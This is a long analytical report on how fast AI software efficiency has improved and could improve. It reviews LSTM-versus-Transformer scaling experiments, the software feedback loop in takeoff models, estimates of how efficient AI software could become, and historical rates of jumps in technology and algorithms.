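The second set of experiments tested whether the missing gains appear only at larger scales. Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million parameters, and retro and modern Transformers with 1.6 to 29 million, all on the same web text. For each design, they tried eight learning rates at each of eleven sizes and used the best ones to set the rate for the main runs. They subtracted a floor of 1.9 from the losses and fitted a power law to the best results at each level of compute.

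The scaling exponent was 0.067 for LSTMs, 0.089 for retro Transformers and 0.093 for modern Transformers, which add four later improvements. Those improvements therefore hardly changed the slope, while the switch from LSTMs to Transformers changed it a lot. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a modern Transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times as much to reach 4.4. In a separate comparison, training with SGD and AdamW gave almost the same slope.

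Another scale-dependent gain came from a change in how developers divide compute between network size and data. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI advised developers with ten times as much compute to make the network about 5.4 times as big and use only 1.9 times as much text. Two years later, DeepMind's "Chinchilla" study found that both should grow by about the same factor. Gundlach and colleagues calculated how much compute the earlier advice would waste if the Chinchilla scaling law is right. Their formula gives a multiplier of 2.6 at 10¹⁶ FLOP, about 1 at 10¹⁹, 3.7 at roughly 10²², and about 46 at 10²⁵. The gain first shrinks and then grows, so it is neither a level shift nor a simple slope shift. It's unclear which advice developers were following, and therefore how much of this gain they obtained.

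Extending all these curves to the compute of a notable model in 2023, about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, gives the following totals.

| Change | Gain at 2023 compute | Share of the total, in orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to early Transformer | 352× | 72% |
| Rebalancing network size and data | 3.7× | 16% |
| Mixture of experts and the smaller improvements | 2.6× | 12% |
| Together | about 3,360× | 100% |

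The total is 6.5 times smaller than the 22,000-fold estimate and equals 2.1-fold progress a year from 2012 to 2023. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the same inventions give only about a 20-fold gain, or 31% a year. A uniform multiplier would apply one of these rates to every developer.

### Progress relative to what?

The difference in slopes also explains why the series of mixture-of-experts Transformers described earlier improves by 63% a year relative to LSTMs but not at all relative to dense Transformers, which use the whole network for every piece of text. The models all have the same design, and each uses about 4.1 times as much training compute as the last, which is the yearly growth among notable models. The 63% improvement requires no new invention after the first model, because the Transformer's existing advantage over the LSTM grows as developers add compute.

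The estimate also depends on which dense Transformers are the baseline. If they follow the 2020 advice, the formula above implies almost no progress around 10¹⁹ FLOP and progress of more than 50% a year around 10²² FLOP.

All these rates can be correct, but they are not equally useful for forecasting. A takeoff model needs an estimate of how much less compute it will take to match the systems developers are using when the simulation starts, so its reference should be a current design. Gundlach and colleagues point out that researchers could keep measuring fast progress relative to a fixed old algorithm without improving on current models.

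The rate of exactly zero depends on Gundlach and colleagues' assumption that mixture of experts gives a constant twofold gain. The two studies Forethought cites against this assumption give very different estimates of the gain, 7× at 10²² FLOP and 20× at 10²⁰ FLOP.

### How far the extrapolation can be trusted

The fits use results from 10¹⁶ FLOP upwards, and the largest Transformer probably took about 2 × 10¹⁷. The headline figures therefore extrapolate nearly five orders of magnitude from data that span a little more than one. Gundlach and colleagues tested the effect of making the gap between the LSTM and Transformer exponents 25% smaller or larger than they measured. When they make the altered curve match the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain in 2023 ranges from 485× to 35,860×. That range includes 22,000×, but also figures up to 45 times smaller, so the rough agreement with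 the historical estimate is weak confirmation. In all these variations, the two scale-dependent changes account for most of the progress.

Poor tuning of the LSTMs could be a bigger problem. Developers spent years learning how to scale Transformers, but hardly anyone has studied how to scale LSTMs. The experiments used a strong recipe from 2017 but left out dropout, a technique that switches off random parts of a network during training. Leaving it out lowered the loss of one small LSTM from 6.5 to 5.9. On the fitted curve for LSTMs, getting the same improvement from scale would take about eight times the compute, which equals the Transformer's whole advantage at the looser loss target. Changing another such setting could narrow the gap considerably, especially if it mattered more in larger models. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, though they found that adding a second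 layer made the LSTMs worse.

The length of the training texts could bias the result in either direction. Every network read 128 tokens (words or parts of words) at a time, which left little room for Transformers to benefit from their strength on long documents. But the training program adjusted the LSTMs on stretches of only 32 tokens, which may have kept them from learning connections between tokens farther apart.

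The experiments also left out changes in data and tokenizers, for which the published estimates are 3× and 1.68×. If both multiplied the total in full, it would rise to about 17,000×, and the Transformer's share would fall from 72% to 60%.

The evidence that the Transformer's advantage over LSTMs grows with compute is stronger than the evidence for how fast it grows. The speech experiments that Schneider-Joseph cited in his review of Davidson's report also found that the advantage grows, roughly as the 0.18 power of compute. Gundlach and colleagues measured exponents that imply a power of 0.28 or 0.39, depending on which design's compute one uses. Over five orders of magnitude of compute, the advantage grows 8-fold with a power of 0.18 and 25-fold with a power of 0.28.

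### Do better designs usually change the exponent?

For years, most researchers thought that a better design lowers the scaling curve without changing its slope. *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), then the largest study of its kind, found that better architectures and optimizers changed the height of the curve but not its exponent. *Data Scaling Laws in NMT* (2022), a study of machine translation, is also commonly cited for this view.

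These findings conflict less with the LSTM result than they seem to. The 2017 study measured how errors fall with more training data, but a takeoff model needs to represent how they fall with more compute. Developers with more compute also build bigger networks, and two designs could gain equally from extra data but unequally from extra parameters. Chen and colleagues say that OpenAI's 2020 study found such a difference between Transformers and LSTMs, because Transformers make better use of long texts, though some theorists have described the same curves as nearly parallel.

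The older view mostly holds for optimizers. A survey in *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) includes one comparison in which exponents stayed between 0.049 and 0.051 across optimizers, so the faster ones lowered the curve with almost no change in its slope.

Comparing exponents from different studies is risky. Published values for Transformers range from about 0.05 to 0.154, a spread four times as wide as the measured gap between Transformers and LSTMs, because researchers use different texts and tokenizers and treat the floor differently. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026), Transformers' exponents changed steadily as the experimenters simplified the training text. Even within one study, according to *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?* (2026), the fitted exponents for network size and data are not directly comparable between ordinary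 and looped networks, because looped networks reuse some of their parameters. It is fairer to compare the lowest loss each design can reach with a given amount of compute.

In the best recent test of newer designs, Chen and colleagues changed one feature at a time and tuned every design separately. One modification rescales the signals between blocks of layers and adds back an earlier block's output. It doesn't change the number of parameters or operations, but its multiplier over a standard Transformer rose from 1.12× at 10¹⁸ FLOP to 1.25× at 10²⁰. When they also added layers partway through training, the multiplier rose from 1.30× to 1.55× over the same range. By contrast, making the standard network deeper gave a constant multiplier of 1.08×.

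They also suggest that the slope changes because standard Transformers waste a larger share of compute as they grow. Later layers alter the prediction less and less, and larger models have more layers. A design that prevents this waste should therefore have a greater advantage in larger models. When they made the networks wider without making them deeper, the first modification's advantage stopped growing, as expected if this explanation is right.

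They also tested their forecast on a model with 7.4 billion parameters, trained with eight times more compute than any run used in the fit. Its loss was slightly lower than predicted. But they trained only the new design at that size, so its estimated advantage of 1.8× there relies on extending the standard Transformer's curve.

Other studies have also found steeper curves. *Coupled Scaling* cites work on networks that predict the forces between atoms, in which building in the relevant physical symmetries changed the exponents for compute, data and parameters. On balance, the evidence suggests that architecture can change the exponent, but most improvements to an existing design change it slightly or not at all. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* estimates that all the improvements to the core learning algorithm since the Transformer amount to perhaps a tenfold gain, and *Pretraining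 progress is mostly data* measured a 3.7-fold gain for published recipes between 2019 and 2025.

### Better designs that look worse when small

Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, had already proposed separating "compute-independent" improvements, which help at every scale, from "compute-dependent" ones, which give most of their benefit at large scale. They classified the Transformer as compute-dependent and estimated its gain from results in the paper that introduced it. The best earlier system for translating English into German took 7.7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP to train, and a basic Transformer did better with 3.3 × 10¹⁸. A comparison with a larger Transformer gave a higher ratio, so they estimated the gain at 20× to 50×. The curves from Gundlach and colleagues give about 77× at 2017 levels of compute.

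Sanderson and colleagues also trained small GPT-2-style models of two sizes. Several of the methods they tested modify attention, the part of a Transformer that relates each word to the others.

| Method | Multiplier at 50 million parameters | Multiplier at 110 million |
|---|---|---|
| Layer normalization | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary position codes | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Both, plus a faster implementation of attention | 3.48 | 1.80 |
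| Multi-query attention, which saves memory | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention, which skips some pairs of words | 0.52 | 0.96 |

The last two methods hurt the smaller model and had roughly no net effect on the larger one, as expected for compute-dependent improvements. However, the combined gain from the supposedly compute-independent improvements also changed with scale, falling by about half when the model roughly doubled in size. The experiments ran for only about a twelfth of the usual number of training steps, and two model sizes are too few to establish a trend.

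The results for the larger model are also inconsistent. Both attention methods reached a lower loss than the baseline, so by the paper's definition their multipliers should be above 1. If the losses are correct, these methods went from clearly worse than the baseline to better than it within a small range of model sizes.

Such a reversal matters if AI needs a new design. The fitted curves for LSTMs and Transformers cross at around 10¹³ FLOP, far less than researchers were using in 2017, so anyone who tried a Transformer at a normal size could see that it was better. A successor might be harder to recognise. Suppose its curve crosses the Transformer's at 10²⁴ FLOP and the exponents have the same ratio as in the LSTM comparison, about 1.4. In a trial at 10²¹ FLOP, the new design would look 16 times less efficient than the Transformer, and researchers would probably abandon it, even though it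 would be 16 times more efficient at 10²⁷ FLOP.

Forethought is more optimistic about discovery, because the advantage of a scale-dependent design grows with compute until researchers can hardly miss it. If nobody had invented the Transformer until 2026, even a badly built one might have beaten LSTMs by a factor of 100, compared with 1,000 for a well-built one. This argument holds only if someone runs the experiment at a large enough scale, and it barely applies to AI researchers with a fixed supply of chips.

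### Replacing the uniform multiplier

Forethought used an earlier version of the paper by Gundlach and colleagues to estimate how much progress came from growing compute. When compute grows in line with the largest budgets from 2017 to 2025, efficiency rises 21,400-fold, doubling about every 7 months. With compute fixed at 10¹⁸ FLOP, it rises 155-fold, doubling about every 13 months. The ratio of the two rates is close to the factor of 9/16 that Davidson and Houlden used to reduce r to allow for fixed hardware. But almost all of the 155-fold gain comes from the switch to the Transformer, so a steady rate of about half the historical one poorly describes both that jump and the much slower progress after it.

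Some modellers think they can ignore changes of exponent. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026), a model of how developers with small budgets catch up with the leaders, represents algorithmic progress as a constant multiplier. It treats a change of exponent as equivalent to multiplying a growth rate by some factor, which leaves its conclusions intact. This can work while compute keeps growing. With an exponent ratio of 1.4, for example, 4.1-fold annual growth in the new design's compute is equivalent to 7.2-fold annual growth on the old curve. But if compute stops growing, its growth rate is zero, and multiplying zero by 1.4 changes nothing, so this approach doesn't work for a software feedback loop on fixed hardware.

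Cunningham and colleagues suggest a different equation as an extreme case:

capability = min(software, compute) × compute

In this equation, better software helps only until it reaches the level of compute. If both are 100, capability is 10,000. Raising software to 10,000 changes nothing, whereas the usual formula, software × compute, would give a million. If compute then rises tenfold to 1,000, capability rises a hundredfold to a million. AI researchers on fixed hardware could therefore accumulate ideas that become useful only when new chips arrive. The equation is too strict for the Transformer, which was already about eight times as efficient as the LSTM in the smallest comparisons. A multiplier that rises gradually with compute fits the measurements better.

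Cunningham and colleagues also offer a counterargument in support of the software feedback loop. Researchers may have found methods that help most at large scale because they expected compute to keep growing and had little reason to look for others. If compute stopped growing, they might look for methods that make better use of the compute they had, as many academic laboratories already do. The experiments can't rule this out, because they test only the methods that people chose to develop.

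The experiments also don't cover reinforcement learning, which has driven much of the progress since 2024. Forethought thinks the gains from reinforcement learning probably depend on scale, because a model has to succeed at a task occasionally before training can reward it, and reports suggest that small models stop improving sooner than large ones. This would be hard to test cleanly, since reinforcement learning follows several other training stages that also affect the result. Companies have the data to study this, but Cunningham and colleagues note that most scaling laws for reinforcement learning remain unpublished.

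## Estimates of how efficient AI software could become

Trends and experiments show how much AI software has improved so far. A model of the software feedback loop also has to assume a limit to that improvement, which modellers call the effective limit. An estimate of this limit based on the properties of deep learning might not apply to the paradigm that succeeds it.

### Why the equations need a ceiling

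If r stayed at Forethought's median of 1.2 instead of falling, each doubling of software would take 0.966 times as long as the one before. The first takes 11.4 days, so infinitely many would fit into less than a year:

11.4 + 11.4 × 0.966 + 11.4 × 0.966² + … = 11.4 / (1 − 0.966) ≈ 335 days

With r at 2.4, software efficiency would become infinite after about 100 days. Some limit must prevent this because, as Forethought points out, no software could make a basic calculator perform as well as a top human expert. Ord notes that exponential growth often turns out to be the first part of an S-curve, and growth towards infinity could level off in the same way. The equation might still describe many orders of magnitude of progress before the limit slows it.

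Ord also describes a second constraint, the generation time, which is how long it takes to go once round the feedback loop. AI researchers have to design an improvement, build it into a new system and put that system to work before the next round can start. Ord proves that capability can become infinite by a definite date only if the rounds shorten fast enough for infinitely many to fit in before that date. Rounds of 1, 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 of a month, and so on, would be fast enough because they add up to two months, whereas rounds of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 of a month, and so on, would not, because their sum grows without limit. If no round can take less than an hour, software capability stays finite on every date, however large each improvement is. Software would still improve for ever, though, so a modeller needs a ceiling to represent the end of progress.

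### What the ceiling does to the pace of progress

In Forethought's simulation, r falls in a straight line to zero at the ceiling:

r = starting r × (1 − distance covered / distance to the ceiling)

Both distances are in OOMs. Progress stops accelerating when r falls to 1, which happens after a fraction 1 − 1/(starting r) of the distance to the ceiling. If r starts at 1.2, that fraction is one sixth, so acceleration ends after 1 OOM if the ceiling is 6 OOMs away and after 2.7 OOMs if it is 16 OOMs away. The table also gives the fastest pace of progress as a multiple of the starting pace, calculated from Forethought's rule with the other inputs at their medians.

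| Distance to the ceiling | Acceleration ends (r starts at 1.2) | Peak pace | Acceleration ends (r starts at 2.4) | Peak pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 OOMs | after 1.0 OOM | 1.2× | after 3.5 OOMs | 9× |
| 11 OOMs | after 1.8 OOMs | 1.3× | after 6.4 OOMs | 58× |
| 16 OOMs | after 2.7 OOMs | 1.5× | after 9.3 OOMs | 360× |

If r starts at 1.2, the height of the ceiling hardly affects the pace. If it starts at 2.4, the peak pace is about 40 times faster with the highest ceiling than with the lowest. In the fastest case, software would double about every 45 minutes at the peak, which is hard to believe when a leading model takes about three months to train. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) gives that training time and puts the theoretical maximum at roughly one doubling of effective compute a day. Forethought tested a variant in which part of each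 software gain goes into shortening training runs, and the results hardly changed. But that variant lets training runs become as short as they need to be, so it leaves out the minimum that Ord describes.

The straight-line fall in r is a guess. Forethought accepts that returns might worsen far from the ceiling, or hold up until software is within an OOM of it. A reader of Forethought's paper used the online version of the model to test other assumptions. Keeping r constant all the way to the ceiling raised the chance of fitting ten years of progress into one from about 18% to 33%, and removing the ceiling raised it to about 60%. Davidson replied that the straight line could also overestimate returns. If r starts at 4 and the ceiling is 15 OOMs away, r stays above 1 in the simulation for more than 11 OOMs, but in reality it could easily fall below 1 after a few.

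The estimate of r also depends on the assumed distance to the ceiling. In their last adjustment, Davidson and Houlden lowered r from 1.7 to 1.2. They assumed that software was about 10 OOMs from its limits, which means that r falls by 0.17 per OOM, and they allowed for 3 OOMs of progress by 2030. The same calculation gives a starting r of about 1.4 if the ceiling is 16 OOMs away, and 0.85 if it is 6 OOMs away, in which case progress would slow down from the beginning. The simulation ignores this connection because it draws r and the distance to the ceiling separately.

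### From an AI researcher down to the brain

Forethought estimates the distance to the ceiling in two stages, first to the efficiency of the human brain and then from there to the ceiling. As in Davidson's 2023 report, the brain's estimated 10¹⁵ operations a second add up to about 10²⁴ FLOP over a lifetime of learning. Forethought assumes that the first AI able to automate all AI research will take 10²⁸ FLOP to train, a tenth of what Epoch AI thinks the largest AI company could manage by the end of the decade. It also assumes that, when running, this AI achieves as much per operation as a human expert's brain. The gap is therefore in learning, for which the AI needs 10,000 times more computation, or 4 OOMs. Davidson and Houlden widen this to between 2 and 6 OOMs because they are unsure of both figures.

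The assumption about how much compute the AI needs to run fits the simulation's starting point. A company that trains the AI at 10²¹ FLOP a second for about four months could then run the equivalent of a million human brains on the same chips. If the company has 1,000 human researchers, that is 1,000 brain equivalents per researcher, or roughly 30 copies of the AI that each think 30 times as fast as a human.

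The brain is a useful comparison because it is a general intelligence that doesn't depend on deep learning. If the figure of 10¹⁵ operations a second is about right, some method of learning reaches expert ability with 10²⁴ FLOP. That total excludes what evolution contributed before birth, although the genome can hold only about a billion bits of it. The upper end of the gap, 10²⁸ FLOP, does depend on the current paradigm, because it is a guess about what deep learning will need to automate AI research. If a new design could do this with 10²⁶ FLOP, the gap between it and the brain would be only 2 orders of magnitude.

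### Seven ways to improve on the brain

Nothing suggests that human learning is as efficient as learning can be. Davidson and Houlden list seven ways in which AI could surpass it.

| Source of improvement | Estimated gain | In OOMs |
|---|---|---|
| More data for a system of the brain's size | 10× to 100,000× | 1 to 5 |
| A larger share of relevant data | 3× to 10× | 0.5 to 1 |
| Better data | 3× to 300× | 0.5 to 2.5 |
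| Freedom from biological constraints | 3× to 100× | 0.5 to 2 |
| Going beyond the natural variation among people | 3× to 10× | 0.5 to 1 |
| Fundamentally better learning rules | 3× to 30× | 0.5 to 1.5 |
| Better coordination | 3× to 10× | 0.5 to 1 |
| Total | | 4 to 14 |

The second and third rows concern what people learn from. A machine-learning expert spends at most eight hours a day on focused learning, and much of what the expert has learned has nothing to do with AI. An AI could study around the clock, and its learning material could be far better. People learn faster from an outstanding teacher, and AI could prepare even better lessons, including demonstrations by systems that surpass any human.

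But somebody has to produce this material. In the comments on Forethought's paper, Davidson agreed that data was one of the model's biggest weaknesses. AI systems would have to generate their own data, and probably wouldn't find a source as convenient as the internet. He added that internet text is poorly suited to teaching many practical skills, so material written for that purpose might work much better.

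The brain has physical constraints. Signals travel slowly between distant regions, and each synapse changes only in response to what happens nearby. A training program can adjust an entire network at once and use the same weights in several places. But AI researchers will have to work with the chips they have, whereas evolution developed the brain's hardware and software together.

To estimate the gains from natural variation, Davidson and Houlden use a rough rule that doubling the computation in a lifetime of learning is worth about 30 IQ points. They suggest that combining the best human mutations, and making more changes of the same kind, might add over 100 points. At that rate, 100 points are equivalent to about ten times as much computation. Evolution searches blindly for learning rules and has to fit them into the genome, while AI could write much longer and more complicated ones. AI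 systems could also coordinate by sharing their internal states directly, which is faster and more precise than language.

Forethought originally gave the upper total as 12 OOMs, then corrected it to 14 after a reader re-added the items. Davidson and Houlden still use 10 as the upper end, because they find 14 extremely high and suspect that some items count the same gain twice. With 2 to 6 OOMs needed to match the brain and 4 to 10 beyond it, the total is 6 to 16. Effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year, so they treat this as 6 to 16 years of progress.

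### How much of the estimate depends on deep learning?

More data has the highest upper figure of any item and depends the most on deep learning. The estimate comes from the Chinchilla scaling law for Transformers, under which a model should be trained on about 20 tokens of text per parameter. Davidson and Houlden count the brain's roughly 10¹⁴ synapses as parameters and each second of thirty years of learning as one data point, which makes 10⁹ data points. The Chinchilla law would call for two million times as many. A smaller network with more data could reach the same loss with much less computation, and Tamay Besiroglu calculated a saving of 4.5 OOMs.

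Subtracting 4.5 OOMs from 10²⁴ leaves about 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. At 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough to train a network with half a billion parameters on 10 billion tokens. This network would be about a third of the size of GPT-2, and Transformers of that size, trained on that much text, are far less capable than a person. So the law can't apply to the brain in this form, perhaps because a second of experience contains far more than a token does, or because brains learn more from each data point.

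Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that the brain may scale in a completely different way. They argue reasonably that more experience would still help, since no animal lives long enough to learn for thousands of years. But this is no reason to expect a gain of 4 or 5 OOMs. Without this item, the other six items add up to 3 to 9 OOMs, and the distance to the ceiling becomes 5 to 15 OOMs. The top of the range falls by only one OOM because they had already cut it by four.

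Freedom from biological constraints is a less obvious case. Today's networks already have the advantages that Davidson and Houlden mention, yet the estimate places them 2 to 6 OOMs behind the brain. These advantages evidently don't make up for whatever lets brains learn so efficiently, and would add to the brain's efficiency only in a system that had both. The gains from better data and coordination are more general, and should apply to almost any AI that learns from examples and runs in many copies.

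Better learning rules are close to what this report means by a change of paradigm, and the estimate attributes only 0.5 to 1.5 OOMs to them. But the first stage probably also involves a change of paradigm, because deep learning may never become as efficient as a brain. Forethought's ceiling applies to any possible AI software, yet its simulation approaches that ceiling smoothly, as though the current paradigm could reach it. If deep learning could close only half of the gap to the brain, progress might stall after 1 to 3 OOMs until researchers found a new paradigm.

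### Saving compute and gaining capability

Better software lets developers reach the same capability with less compute, or a higher capability with the same compute. Forethought uses the second sense when it counts orders of magnitude beyond the brain. It thinks there may be much less room to reduce the compute needed for a given capability, since nobody could train a human-level AI with the computation that GPT-4 uses to produce a single token.

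Most historical evidence measures how much less compute is needed to match an earlier level of performance. Epoch AI found that the compute needed to match GPT-2 fell a hundredfold over three years, but it found no much larger gain over any period. Forethought mentions this as a reason to doubt such a high ceiling. A reader objected that one would expect less room for this kind of improvement, and Davidson agreed that this weakened the case against a high ceiling.

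Researchers could measure gains in capability by training the best model they can with GPT-2's compute, then estimating how much compute 2019 methods would have needed to match it. Davidson knew of no such data. His earlier comparison of the chess programs Fritz and Stockfish suggests that the two measures can differ by many orders of magnitude.

The range of 6 to 16 OOMs also combines the two measures. The gap between the AI researcher and the brain is a saving in compute, because the brain reaches the same ability with 10²⁴ FLOP instead of 10²⁸. The OOMs beyond the brain are gains in capability with compute held fixed. Adding the two is valid if better software brings only level shifts. If brain-like learning also had a steeper scaling curve, a saving of 4 OOMs at the level of a human expert could correspond to many more OOMs at higher levels. If the curve for today's networks flattened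 below the ceiling, no finite number of OOMs would describe the distance to it.

### Limits that apply to any design

Physics sets some limits that don't depend on how AI works. Landauer's principle gives a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information, which allows about 3 × 10²⁰ erasures per joule. *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) converts this into operations. Arithmetic on two 8-bit numbers produces one 8-bit result, so it erases about 8 bits, or perhaps 10 with the intermediate steps. The limit is then about 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per joule, 6.5 OOMs above today's 10¹³. If the brain does 10¹⁵ operations a second on 20 watts, it performs about 5 × 10¹³ per joule, about 6 OOMs below the limit. Reversible computing, which avoids erasing information, could in principle exceed this limit.

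These are limits on how many operations hardware can perform per joule, whereas a software ceiling limits how much an AI can achieve with those operations. Estimating a ceiling on effective compute requires both. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* estimates about 6 OOMs from better chips and 5 from making more of them, and adds these to its software estimate, which is 13 OOMs in the summary and 12 in the main text.

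Davidson and colleagues expect about 2 OOMs of improvement from the current paradigm for chips, and about 6 in total if chipmakers found some way to approach Landauer's limit, which is set by physics. For software, they estimate only the limit across all possible designs. Takeoff models would benefit from a separate estimate of the limit for deep learning.

Computer scientists can sometimes prove limits on how efficient software can be at precisely defined tasks, such as finding a minimum spanning tree, the cheapest set of links that connects every point in a network. Zadeh (2026), in *Lowerbound for Minimum Spanning Tree*, shows that any algorithm that learns about the costs of links only by comparing two at a time must, on some networks, make more than 1.641 comparisons per link in the worst case. Zadeh also gives an algorithm that always needs fewer than 5.824 comparisons per link, so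 no future algorithm of this type can lower that worst-case figure by more than a factor of 3.55.

The proof counts the cases an algorithm must distinguish. Each comparison has two possible results, so an algorithm that makes d comparisons can distinguish at most 2^d cases. Zadeh illustrates this with six points and the 15 links between them. There are ten ways to divide the points into two groups of three. For each division, Zadeh describes a set of possible costs for which the algorithm must make at least 12 comparisons whose results it cannot predict, so each division produces at least 2^12, or 4,096, cases. The ten divisions together produce at least 40,960 cases, but 15 comparisons can distinguish only 32,768, so the algorithm sometimes needs at least 16.

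This kind of proof covers algorithms that nobody has invented yet, whereas the best known method can be a poor guide to what is possible. Before Zadeh's algorithm, the best explicit guarantee for this problem was 944 comparisons per link, about 160 times higher. But a proof requires an exact definition of the task and of the operations an algorithm may use, and nobody can define "doing AI research as well as an expert" that precisely. Even if somebody could, the proof would limit how far software improvements could reduce the compute needed for that task, but would not show how capable an AI could become with a fixed amount of compute.

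### Is the range too narrow?

Neither physics nor mathematics can narrow the range for AI software, so estimates depend on judgement. One reader of Forethought's paper asked why fundamental improvements in learning should give a 3- to 30-fold gain, rather than 300-fold or 3-million-fold. They found no argument in the paper against the larger numbers and worried that the equations and the Monte Carlo simulation would make guesses look like evidence.

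Davidson conceded much of this. He called that item "especially ungrounded" because it covered every improvement the other items had missed, and said he had asked interviewees to guess the size of possible gains. He agreed that the true uncertainty was much wider than the simulation's. He still defended the model because it shows openly how this uncertainty affects the forecast, and he thought the paper did contain some evidence. Ten OOMs is more than the total efficiency gain in many technologies, and comparable to the gain in computing hardware. Another reader found the upper end less extreme, because the cost of transistors fell by about 8 OOMs between 1969 and 2005, long before anyone had reached the limits of technology.

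If Forethought's starting assumptions hold, the brain shows that AI software can become at least 2 to 6 orders of magnitude more efficient, but it doesn't set an upper limit. Past gains in other technologies make a very high limit seem less likely, though they are weak evidence about learning methods that nobody has tried.

Davidson reran the simulation with up to 16 OOMs beyond the brain instead of 10, although he thought 16 was too high. The chance of fitting at least three years of progress into one hardly changed. The chance of fitting at least ten years into one rose by about 10 percentage points, and the chance of 15 years in four months rose from almost nothing to about 10%. A higher ceiling mainly affects the extreme outcomes because progress accelerates only when r starts above 1, which happens in 58% of draws from Forethought's range. In the other 42%, progress slows from the start,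 and a higher ceiling only makes it slow more gradually.

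## Historical evidence on how often technologies jump

Extrapolating a trend cannot predict a break in it, as *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out in a review of forecasting methods. A modeller can estimate how likely a break is by counting how often other technologies made decades' worth of progress in one step.

### Jumps in 38 trends

AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, published the best-known count of this kind, *Discontinuous progress investigation*, in 2015 and last updated it substantially in 2020. The investigation covers 38 trends, such as the length of bridges and the speed of crossing the Atlantic.

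The researchers measure a jump by how many years ahead of the earlier trend it came. Suppose a technology scored 600 units five years ago and had been gaining two units a year. If a new invention scores 800 today, it has added 200 units, which would have taken a hundred years at the old rate. It took five, so the jump is worth 95 years. A jump is "substantial" if it is worth at least ten years and "large" if it is worth at least a hundred. It is "robust" if the researchers judge that the earlier trend was clear enough for the new point to lie well outside it.

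They found 88 substantial jumps. Of these, 39 were large, and 14 were both large and robust. Ten events, including the first transatlantic telegraph and the first nuclear weapons, produced those 14 jumps. Twelve of the 38 trends (32%) contained at least one large, robust jump.

Another of the ten events was the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919. Ocean liners had been getting faster for about eighty years, and the record was about 26 knots. John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew across in a modified bomber at an average of 106 knots. AI Impacts calculates a jump of 351 years, which implies liners had been gaining about 0.22 knots a year.

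AI Impacts gathered about ninety suggestions of technologies that might have jumped, partly by offering a bounty and by searching online for pictures of abrupt graphs. It then looked for measures that had good data and seemed likely to contain a jump. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* acknowledges that this probably skews the collection heavily towards large jumps, so the 32% is at best a loose upper bound for technology in general.

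The size of a jump also depends on the assumed shape of the earlier trend. The *Great Eastern*, a steamship of 1858, weighed about five times as much as any ship before it, which put it about 400 years ahead of a linear or exponential trend. But the size of British warships, which AI Impacts used as a proxy, had been growing along an accelerating curve, and the *Great Eastern* was only 11 or 13 years ahead of that curve. A modeller who expects AI progress to accelerate will likewise count fewer jumps than one who expects steady growth.

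In *A prior for technological discontinuities* (2020), Nuño Sempere tried to avoid the selection problem by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list whose editors probably didn't have jumps in mind. Relying mostly on Wikipedia articles and his own judgement, he found a big jump in 12 (24%). He guessed that a third of those would meet AI Impacts' definition of large and robust, which gives 4 in 50. His count may be too high, because AI Impacts had already investigated eight of his technologies and found jumps in only three, whereas Sempere considered a big jump plausible in seven.

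### Algorithms that improve in steps

Algorithms resemble AI software more than ships and bridges do. Sherry and Thompson (2021), in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, used 57 textbooks and more than 1,100 research papers to trace the history of 113 families of algorithms. A family contains the known methods for solving one problem, such as sorting a list. They counted a new algorithm as an improvement only if its worst-case work grew more slowly with the size of the problem. On average, a family had 1.44 improvements after its first algorithm.

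One family of algorithms finds the stretch of consecutive numbers with the largest sum in a list. The table gives the number of steps each algorithm takes for a list of n numbers, leaving out constant factors, and the resulting gain over the first algorithm.

| Date | Steps | Gain for 1,000 numbers | Gain for 1 million numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1977 | n³ | 1× | 1× |
| By 1979 | n² | 1,000× | 1 million× |
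| By 1979 | n log n | 100,000× | 50 billion× |
| 1982 | n | 1 million× | 1 trillion× |

Each improvement was a slope shift, since its value grew with the length of the list. Progress stopped in 1982 because any method has to read all n numbers.

Most families improved much less. Just under half hardly improved, even on large problems, while 14% improved by an average of more than 1,000% a year. For many of that 14%, the work required by the first algorithm grew exponentially with problem size, so even moderately sized problems were impractical to solve until someone found a method that scaled better, a slope shift that in practice amounts to a new-capability shift.

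| Problem size | Median improvement per year | Families that improved faster than hardware |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6% | 18% |
| 1 million | 15% | 30% |
| 1 billion | 28% | 43% |

Sherry and Thompson also calculated how often an algorithm family moves to a faster class. The chance of going from n³ steps to n² was 1.55% a year, and from n² to n it was 0.5%. These rates may be the nearest thing to a historical base rate for slope shifts.

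Sherry and Thompson's data are only a rough guide to AI. They include only algorithms that give exact solutions to exactly defined problems, which leaves out approximate methods and therefore nearly everything a neural network does. A theoretical improvement may also have no practical value. The Coppersmith–Winograd algorithm for multiplying matrices needs fewer steps than earlier methods when the matrices are large enough, but its fixed overhead is so large that, as far as Sherry and Thompson know, nobody has implemented it. They checked 65% of the algorithm families and found that such cases are rare.

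Practical performance tends to improve more smoothly than theory does. In *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, Grace (2013) found mostly incremental improvements that formed a fairly smooth curve. A working program usually combines several algorithms with a lot of engineering, so a breakthrough in one part probably improves the whole program by less.

### AI trends across changes of method

The switch to deep learning is the obvious test of whether a change of paradigm shows up as a jump in AI performance. The switch gathered pace in 2012, when the neural network AlexNet won ImageNet, an annual image recognition contest. That win did more than any other event to establish the current paradigm, but AI Impacts found that AlexNet's error rate was less than ten years ahead of the trend, which is too little to count as a substantial jump. The trend is very uncertain because only two years of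 earlier results were available.

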